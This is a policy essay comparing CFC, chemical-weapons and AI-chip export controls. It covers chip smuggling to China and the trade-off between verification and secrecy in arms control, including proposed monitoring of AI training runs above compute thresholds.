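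Inspectors and export controls are only part of the reason these states did not build nuclear weapons. Many had no enemy that would justify the expense, and others, such as Japan and West Germany, had American protection. The taboo on using nuclear weapons may also have made them less attractive to own. Governments that tried to build them provide better evidence of the controls' effect. South Korea sought a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s as part of a weapons effort, and gave it up after Washington put the alliance in question. Iraq worked on enrichment for about a decade without producing enough material for a bomb. Scarce material slowed both projects enough for other countries to find out and intervene, though they bombed some of the Iraqi sites before they knew what was there.

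## Physical controls under commercial pressure: ozone-depleting gases, chemical weapons and AI chips

Controls on nuclear material mostly constrain governments, and only a few reactor companies lost large orders because of them. Other physical controls interfere with ordinary business. The Montreal Protocol took a profitable family of gases off the market, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of commercial plants, and American export rules keep Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, out of much of the Chinese market.

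### Phasing out CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, nonflammable and barely toxic gases that companies used for decades in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and releases chlorine that destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

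The Montreal Protocol limits production because hundreds of millions of households used CFCs but only a small number of chemical companies made them. The American company DuPont made about a quarter. Each government reports how much its companies make, import and export, and has to keep both production and consumption under a ceiling. Consumption is calculated as production plus imports minus exports, so governments don't have to count the products that contain CFCs. The first ceilings would have halved CFC use by about the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to end almost all production and consumption by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund paid for by rich countries helped their factories convert.

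The protocol also bars members from trading CFCs with countries outside it. Suppose that free production is worth 10 to a country, and that losing all its trade in CFCs and goods made with them would cost it 25. The country gains by staying out only while members account for less than 40% of that trade. The protocol could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so most outsiders faced a large loss from the start, and every country eventually joined. The ban also stopped companies from escaping the limits by moving their plants to a non-member and shipping the gas back.

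DuPont had resisted regulation for years, and it stopped most of its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so no customer would buy them while CFCs were on sale. In 1986 the company supported international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), explain this partly as business strategy, since a ban would create a market for new chemicals that DuPont was well placed to supply. The science had become much stronger by 1988, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The company might have been less willing to give up a product that made up half its sales.

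The phase-out of CFCs created a black market in the 1990s. Developing countries could still make CFCs legally, and smugglers shipped them to the United States, where scarcity and a tax had raised the price. In Miami, officials reportedly ranked CFCs second to cocaine among smuggled goods by value. The smuggling shrank as car and refrigerator owners replaced their old equipment.

### The return of CFC-11

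By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam. Old foam still leaked it, so emissions should have declined slowly. Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions had risen (*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, 2018).

Scientists can work out global emissions without visiting a factory:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed in the air

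CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere, so roughly 2% of it breaks down each year. The air held roughly 5 million tonnes, so about 100,000 tonnes broke down annually. If the total fell by only 35,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been about 65,000 tonnes. Montzka's team found that the decline slowed by about half after 2012, and calculated that emissions in 2014 to 2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, above the 2002 to 2012 average. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, and measurements in Hawaii suggested a source in eastern Asia.

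In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions, and the researchers used weather models to work out where the polluted air had come from. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody located the source of the rest, because most of the world had no station near enough.

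Foam makers seem to have used CFC-11 to save a small amount of money. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using the chemical, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. China then inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production.

Two papers in 2021 found that the rise in CFC-11 emissions had largely been reversed. Montzka's team calculated that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that eastern China's annual emissions were about 10,000 tonnes lower than in 2014 to 2017, back to their level before the rise. Emissions of two related chemicals had fallen there a year or two earlier, which suggests that factories stopped making CFC-11 before the foam makers ran out of it.

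Verification succeeded here, but in an unusual way. The Montreal Protocol has no inspectorate, and the official production reports showed nothing wrong. Chemists caught the violation because secret production adds to the total amount of the gas in the atmosphere, which anyone with the right instruments can measure. They still needed about five years to notice and publish. That delay was tolerable because ozone damage builds up slowly, but a country a year away from a nuclear bomb would have finished it long before then. The foam made in those years still contains somewhere between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11, most of which will eventually leak.

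### Inspecting the chemical industry

Factories need many of the chemicals that go into chemical weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes, but one chemical step turns it into mustard gas. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its holder has it for a permitted use and in an amount that suits that use. The convention also lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules.

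| Schedule | Examples | Ordinary uses | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none outside research and medicine | A country may hold one tonne in total |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes, in modest amounts | Plants usually declare above 1 tonne a year and accept inspection above 10 |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics and nylon, in bulk | Plants declare above 30 tonnes a year and accept inspection above 200 |

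The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice, and the inspectors can stay for up to four days. They compare purchases with output and sales, walk through the plant, and may take samples to confirm that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. In a normal year the OPCW makes about 240 industrial inspections across nearly 5,000 eligible sites. An average site therefore has about a 5% chance of a visit, although inspectors visit the riskiest plants more often.

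The chemical industry helped write these rules. Western firms had sold Iraq many of the ingredients for the gas it used against Iran and the Kurds in the 1980s. One Dutch trader, Frans van Anraat, supplied more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, and a court in The Hague later convicted him of complicity in war crimes. Large companies wanted to distance themselves from such suppliers, so they hosted trial inspections and negotiated protection for their trade secrets. In the United States, their trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, partly because countries in the convention would stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it in 2000. The association estimated that staying out could cost American firms up to $600 million a year in sales.

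The chemical industry's support was real, but the ban on nerve gas took away almost none of its income, which comes from plastics, medicines and fertiliser. The convention is therefore better evidence that an industry will accept inspectors than that inspectors can stop an industry from doing something lucrative.

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States destroyed the last of this stock in July 2023, eleven years after its extended deadline. No other treaty has eliminated so many weapons under international inspection. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but it kept some of its capability. Its forces used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine repeatedly. Chlorine is not on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals, because cities need it to treat water. The British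 government also blames Russia for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury in 2018 with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union.

Routine visits to commercial plants could hardly have prevented either government from doing this. The convention has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which lets any member demand a short-notice visit to any place in another member's territory. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

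### Why so few companies can make AI chips

Hundreds of firms could make mustard gas or CFC-11, but only a few can make a leading AI chip, and a competitor would have to match several of those few at once. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, supply nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

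High fixed costs keep the number of chipmakers small. A $20 billion factory that makes ten million chips over its life would add $2,000 to the cost of each chip, but if it made only one million, it would add $20,000. The company with the most customers can therefore charge less, and it gets more practice at reducing defects. Nvidia also has an advantage in software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips where they can get them.

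American tools and technology go into nearly all of this. The United States therefore claims authority over advanced chips made with them anywhere, including in Taiwan, and since October 2022 has used it to restrict what China can buy. The controls aim to keep one rival behind, so they do not restrain frontier AI as such, but they are the best available test of whether anyone can deny AI chips to a determined, well-funded buyer.

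### Smugglers and landlords

Nvidia first responded by designing weaker chips that met the rules. One of these, the H20, earned the company almost $18 billion in China before the US government began to require a licence for the chip in April 2025. The US government relented in July, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases.

Other sellers ignored the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had less than a tenth of the world total.

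Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating smuggling in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers this number because some allegations may be false, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each might sell, and gives 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share is 80%, most of the smuggling is already public, but if it is 10%, the total could be several times what anyone has alleged.

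Two earlier estimates are in the same range, at 140,000 chips for 2024 and 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. They add little confidence, because the second estimate and Epoch AI's dealer method both draw on the first. The underlying data are also limited. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the figures were probably unreliable.

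Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, find signs of at least $11 billion in suspicious shipments in 2026. Such gaps also have innocent causes, since countries record origins and destinations differently and the customs category includes ordinary servers. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which makes sense only if many of them contain AI chips.

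The profits from smuggling AI chips are large. The chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a dealer who gets $100 million of servers into China could make a gross profit of $50 million to $100 million. Selling the chips within China is not a crime under Chinese law. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) found restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities.

Chinese companies could also use the chips without importing them, by renting time on servers abroad. This was generally legal, but it can be hard to distinguish from smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion and rented many of them to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. According to Grunewald (2026), *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find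 about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all the chips in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. An auditor had to visit the buildings to check for the chips, because they emit nothing that a distant station could detect. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the AI compute available to China.

### Licensed sales in 2026

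While smugglers were evading the controls, the American government was loosening them. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The government began to consider licences case by case in January 2026 and approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips went from Taiwan through the United States, which collected a 25% tariff on them. The government therefore earned money by relaxing its own restriction, and a rule is easier to treat as a fee when it has a price, as parents in the Haifa day-care centres did.

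Beijing then held up the imports. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that some 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, which is hard to reconcile with 600,000 waiting chips, since these would cost $15 billion at about $25,000 each. Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China, fewer than the number of chips that Nvidia's auditors at first could not find at Megaspeed.

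In November Huang resigned after admitting an affair with a Megaspeed executive. His interim successor, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the licensed shipments had stopped, but did not say why. Estrada's *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (2026) reports that Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and that its compliance teams now report directly to Kress. The chair said that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but by 4 December Nanos and colleagues were describing him as back in the job. AP's *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Senate will question the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department regulates the exports, about the sales.

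### The rule on remote access

On 19 November a new American rule closed much of the rental route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The requirement applies worldwide and also covers later transfers and changes of use.

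The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Even running without interruption at 10^15 operations a second each, 760 chips would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule also adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold just by splitting a large cluster into small ones.

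Sellers also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists exemptions for American companies that file monthly reports and for the recommendation systems of shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although it is the bureau's own. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

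The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives an early idea of the effect. People familiar with Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, said it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Its rival Z.AI might have to delay its next flagship model into 2027. The sources are anonymous, and Z.AI's model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The rental price of one of Nvidia's newest chips also fell 7% during November, which might mean Chinese customers were leaving.

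If the Moonshot estimate is right, the rule would roughly halve the pace of one of China's best laboratories. But Moonshot may have other sources of chips. White House official Michael Kratsios accused it in July of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Chinese financing documents also indicate that it rents banned servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

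### The argument over selling to China

Huang has argued for years that the controls defeat their own purpose. He says that if Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, they will learn to use Huawei's chips, and America will lose revenue and influence over how the world builds AI. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling surrender of the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) agree that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips.

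The critics in Washington answer that Chinese laboratories lack compute more than anything else, so every chip Nvidia sells them narrows America's lead. They can point to how far behind China's own chip production is. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of compute, based on the number and power of its chips, is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch up, mainly because export controls also deny China the best chipmaking equipment. A shortage of fast memory probably limits Huawei too.

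Beijing's behaviour in 2026 counts against Huang's argument. China held back H200 imports that Washington was willing to allow, because it wanted to depend less on American technology. Nvidia could reply that four years of controls had taught China not to rely on American suppliers. That may be true, but selling more chips now would not undo it. The critics' case has a weakness too, because Moonshot and others still built models good enough to worry their American competitors. The controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers and have probably slowed them, but have not put them more than several months behind the frontier.

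Nvidia has not suffered much so far. Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, report that its quarterly revenue had risen 103% in a year. The commercial pressure on the controls comes more from the very large market they put out of reach, and from smaller firms that can make a fortune on a single shipment, than from financial trouble at Nvidia.

### Where controls lasted

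| | CFCs | Chemical weapons | AI chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it feasible? | Yes, with an established industry | Yes, with century-old chemistry | Yes, the chips were already on sale elsewhere |
| Who stood to gain? | CFC makers, and later foam makers saving on costs | Some armies, and a few traders in ingredients | Nvidia, smugglers, data-centre owners and Chinese laboratories |
| What stopped them? | Production limits, the trade ban and substitutes | Stigma, inspection, and better weapons for most armies | Licences, prosecutions, scarce supply and lately Beijing |
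| How long did it hold? | Since 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere, with one large known breach | Since 1997 for most countries, with repeated violations by a few | Since 2022, with large leaks throughout |

In the table's cases, physical controls lasted where buyers had a substitute and firms gained from rules that applied to every firm. Refrigerator makers could switch to other gases, which DuPont could sell them. Armies had more effective weapons than gas, and chemical companies got a clean reputation and secure export markets. But Chinese laboratories have nothing as good as Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia gains nothing from a rule that sends its Chinese customers to Huawei.

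The Montreal Protocol provides a test of the first half because it also covers methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests. The same treaty and trade rules applied as for CFCs, but strawberry growers in California had no good alternative. Rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide by 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions that year for more than a third of its earlier consumption, and some growers kept using it for another decade. So substitutes seem to matter even when the rest of the system is the same.

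A ban can fail even when a legal substitute exists. Foam makers had an alternative to CFC-11 but went back to the banned gas to save a little money. Nuclear safeguards, by contrast, have mostly held even though nuclear weapons have no substitute. Governments backed those safeguards with alliances, sanctions and sometimes bombing, and few governments would go that far to stop a shipment of servers.

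Substitutes helped the Montreal Protocol, but better Chinese chips would weaken the export controls. A new refrigerant keeps food cold without harming the ozone layer, so it removes the reason to cheat. Developers who can train the same model on Huawei chips don't need Nvidia's, which removes the chokepoint the controls rely on.

The second half of the generalisation is harder to test, because the three cases differ in more than their effect on firms. Nearly every country accepted the two treaties, and each treaty bans the same things for everyone. But one country imposed the chip controls on another, which has a strong reason to help its companies evade them. Chemical and CFC makers might have fought a rule that applied only to them, and Nvidia might object less to a rule that also applied to Huawei.

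## Why states refuse inspection

A rule that applies equally to every country can still fail if governments won't let anyone check whether they comply. Some governments refuse even though they intend to obey. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because inspectors would have seen how little war material it had. Ministers feared that the French would then stop believing Britain's promise to help defend them against Germany.

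### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle. Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and rivals that cut back together could keep the same balance of power for less money. Fear of cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't, but a country could remove that fear by letting its rival look anywhere. Their explanation for why this rarely happens goes roughly as follows:

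1. A government accepts limits only if it expects to catch a rival that breaks them. The faster the rival could arm, and the more it would gain, the better the monitoring has to be.
2. Satellites and spies are sometimes good enough, and then an agreement needs no inspectors.
3. Otherwise the rival has to let inspectors in, and they may also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race.
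4. If they learn too much, their government does better by exploiting the secrets than by keeping the agreement. The rival foresees this and refuses.
5. So there is no agreement if the least access that would reveal cheating is more than the most that would be safe.

They call this the transparency–security trade-off. Suppose, as in the earlier nuclear example, that a government is deterred only if the chance of detection is above 25%. If each site open to inspection adds one percentage point, inspectors need 26 sites. Now suppose that each site also reveals secrets worth 2 to the inspecting country, which values the agreement at 40. Beyond 20 sites, that country would gain more by using the secrets than by keeping the agreement, so no number of sites is both sufficient and safe. If the inspectors learned only half as much at each site, up to 40 sites would be safe, and any number from 26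 to 40 would work.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 fit the argument. The great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft, where limits would have required inspections.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. He had good reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that the two countries would have avoided the war if inspections had not endangered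 the regime. That is hard to establish, since some people in Washington wanted Saddam gone anyway, but the case shows that refusing inspection is weak evidence of guilt.

### Silos, fermenters and computing clusters

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors need to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it affects how many other secrets inspectors will come across.

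| Technology | Can observers tell forbidden from permitted use? | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | Yes, since about 1970 | Low | American and Soviet limits, at first without inspectors |
| Plants that make nuclear material | Not without going inside | Low | Inspections by the IAEA |
| Fermenters | Hardly, even from inside | High in civilian industry | A ban without inspectors |
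| AI computing clusters | They can see the building but not what the chips are computing | High | No agreement |

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. At the time, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s many missiles were in silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the two countries agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe think the silos mattered more. Both probably helped, since a satellite photograph is useful only if the forbidden object looks different from the permitted one.

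Five of the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe studied, including drones and cyber weapons, have been both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They found an arms control agreement for only one of the five, biotechnology. But five cases is a small sample, and the researchers rated the technologies knowing how the negotiations had turned out.

Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study, so the table's last row draws on Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026). Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, places computing clusters uneasily between silos and fermenters. A large cluster is visible from outside, as a silo is, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. They expect attempts to control military AI to fail, and suggest that governments regulate how countries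 use it instead of what they possess.

Their pessimism applies less to a limit on frontier training runs. A compute threshold covers every large run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would have to distinguish large training runs from other heavy use of the same chips. That may be easier than telling a military model from a civilian one. High integration would still be a problem, because inspectors would be working in buildings that hold other secrets.

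### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Chayes (2021) explains in *Arms Control and Verification* that remote sensors could not reveal what a laboratory contained, and that East and West could not agree on inspections inside laboratories. The United States had also given up its biological weapons in 1969 and doubted their military value, so it had less reason to insist on inspections.

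After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not establish the cause until relations improved. The West learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors, starting in 1989. Russia's president admitted to it in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect.

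Inspectors might not have done much better. Biologists can grow a weapon from a tiny sample and later destroy it, so unlike with plutonium, there is no fixed stock to count. Even after the Gulf War, when inspectors in Iraq had very wide powers, the government hid most of its biological programme from them. Coe and Vaynman credit its discovery to the chance defection of Saddam's son-in-law after a family quarrel.

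Negotiators in Geneva tried to add inspections to the convention between 1995 and 2001. Their draft protocol would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and plants, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch cheats and would endanger its defensive research and its companies' trade secrets. The American drug industry had lobbied against routine visits, also to protect trade secrets.

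Those objections closely match the trade-off, since the Americans thought the proposed access would not reveal cheating but would still expose too much to be safe. Other disputes also contributed to the failure, and Daley mentions, for example, export controls, which some developing countries wanted to loosen. European governments with large drug companies were willing to accept the draft, so the technology did not rule out inspections for everyone.

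Businesses opposed inspection for biological weapons, but they had little reason to oppose the ban itself, because no company was losing sales over it. Chemical companies, by contrast, had accepted inspectors to protect their reputation and exports. In 2026 the Biological Weapons Convention still had no standing system of verification.

### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 dispute over a nuclear test ban is better evidence of why states refuse inspection, because both sides accepted inspections in principle and argued mostly about how many to allow. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the dispute to a 1958 conference of scientists, who thought that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. But instruments could not always tell a test from an earthquake, so somebody would have to visit the site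 of a suspicious tremor.

The Americans first wanted 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They came down to between eight and ten, then to seven. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the visits would work. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept three at most.

A misunderstanding made things worse. The American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean remembered mentioning eight to ten visits, but the Soviets apparently understood two to four. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 to accept two or three, thinking this was an American offer. Kennedy corrected him, and in July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his acceptance.

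A rough calculation shows how much the difference mattered. The original figure of 20 implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If ten of these were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have had a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits 53%. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Seven visits were clearly more useful than three, but no seismologist could say that 53% was adequate and 27% was not. Both would have met the 25% standard used in the earlier example.

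The trade-off explains why Moscow disliked inspections. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness, much as the British had feared in their own case. Coe and Vaynman also cite a secret American paper from 1963 that identified giving away information about military targets as the main Soviet concern. But the trade-off does not easily explain the gap between three and seven inspections a year. If three were safe, four more would probably not have exposed the country to attack, especially with rules about where inspectors could go.

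Domestic politics explains more of states' refusal. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that the country needed to keep testing to stay ahead in nuclear weapons, and their opposition could have defeated a treaty in the Senate. Coe and Vaynman argue that such hawks matter only because the trade-off prevents the access that would satisfy them, but the Joint Chiefs would have had this reason to object even if inspectors could catch every secret test.

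The treaty signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground.

### What counts as adequate

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that people who do not want an agreement exploit the real difficulties of checking it. In the test-ban debate, one difficulty was that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The physics was sound, but nobody knew how easily a government could dig such a cavity and hide the work. Daley recounts from Gallagher's history that opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy and supporters stressed how hard it would be, so either side could call the verification adequate or inadequate without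 getting the science wrong.

Some governments have also demanded inspections to prevent an agreement. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the missile talks around 1970. President Nixon had told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets would almost certainly refuse inspection.

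A government's public complaint about verification may be an excuse, which complicates the evidence for the trade-off. Vaynman and Volpe rely heavily on the failed talks about anti-satellite weapons, and on a 1984 report in which the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban. But SIPRI cites an analysis which found that many officials who used this argument opposed any such agreement, and other analysts thought a ban could be verified quite well.

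Secret documents are more convincing than public statements, because they weren't written to persuade the public. In 1951 CIA analysts warned that freer inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The trade-off between catching violations and protecting secrets is therefore real, though politicians also exaggerate it. Technical evidence can show how likely inspectors are to miss a violation, but politicians have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

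### When better monitoring is also better spying

In August 2026 Daley applied this reasoning to AI. He imagined an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a compute threshold and let monitors check it. Neither country would have to stop training, and each would get some warning of what the other was about to build.

To check that a training run stayed below the threshold, monitors might want to know how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same data could reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power in an emergency, which sites do military work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. AI makes such inferences easier. Analysts could use it to combine a few routine usage figures with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records, and could re-examine old data whenever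 a better model came out. A government deciding what to disclose therefore has to consider what future AI systems might help others infer from it.

Daley thinks this can become a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads each side to disclose less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use the doubt to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks make spying easier.

The earlier example shows how better monitoring could prevent an agreement. Suppose inspectors need access to 26 sites and the state can safely open up to 40. If AI analysis doubles the chance of detection from each site, inspectors need only 13. But if it also quadruples the value of the secrets they learn there, the state can safely open only 10, and an agreement is no longer possible. If the secrets only double in value, the state can safely open 20, and an agreement is still possible. The outcome depends on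 how fast the value of the secrets grows relative to the chance of detection, which nobody has measured for computing clusters.

Spy satellites made missile agreements easier because governments no longer needed to let inspectors in. If American and Chinese intelligence agencies can already learn most of what monitors would see, an agreement would give away little more. The danger that Daley describes is greatest for information that only the monitors could get, such as records from inside a cluster.

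His argument also assumes that both governments want an agreement. He grants that a country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has little reason to give its rival any warning. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that adversaries must be open to a deal before the details of verification matter. The current climate for a deal is poor. New START, the last binding agreement that gave the United States and Russia a view of each other's strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*).

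### Disclosing only the answer

One solution is to design checks that reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles came close to this. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. Later it proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the facility was a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. The Americans knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but considered that risk acceptable.

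Daley wants the same quality in AI monitoring and calls it filterability. Monitors would receive an answer to a narrow question, such as whether a cluster had carried out an undeclared run above the threshold. The inspected country could check what they had collected, kept and passed on, so it would not have to trust their discretion. An international inspectorate alone might not reassure it enough, given what happened to the inspection teams in Iraq.

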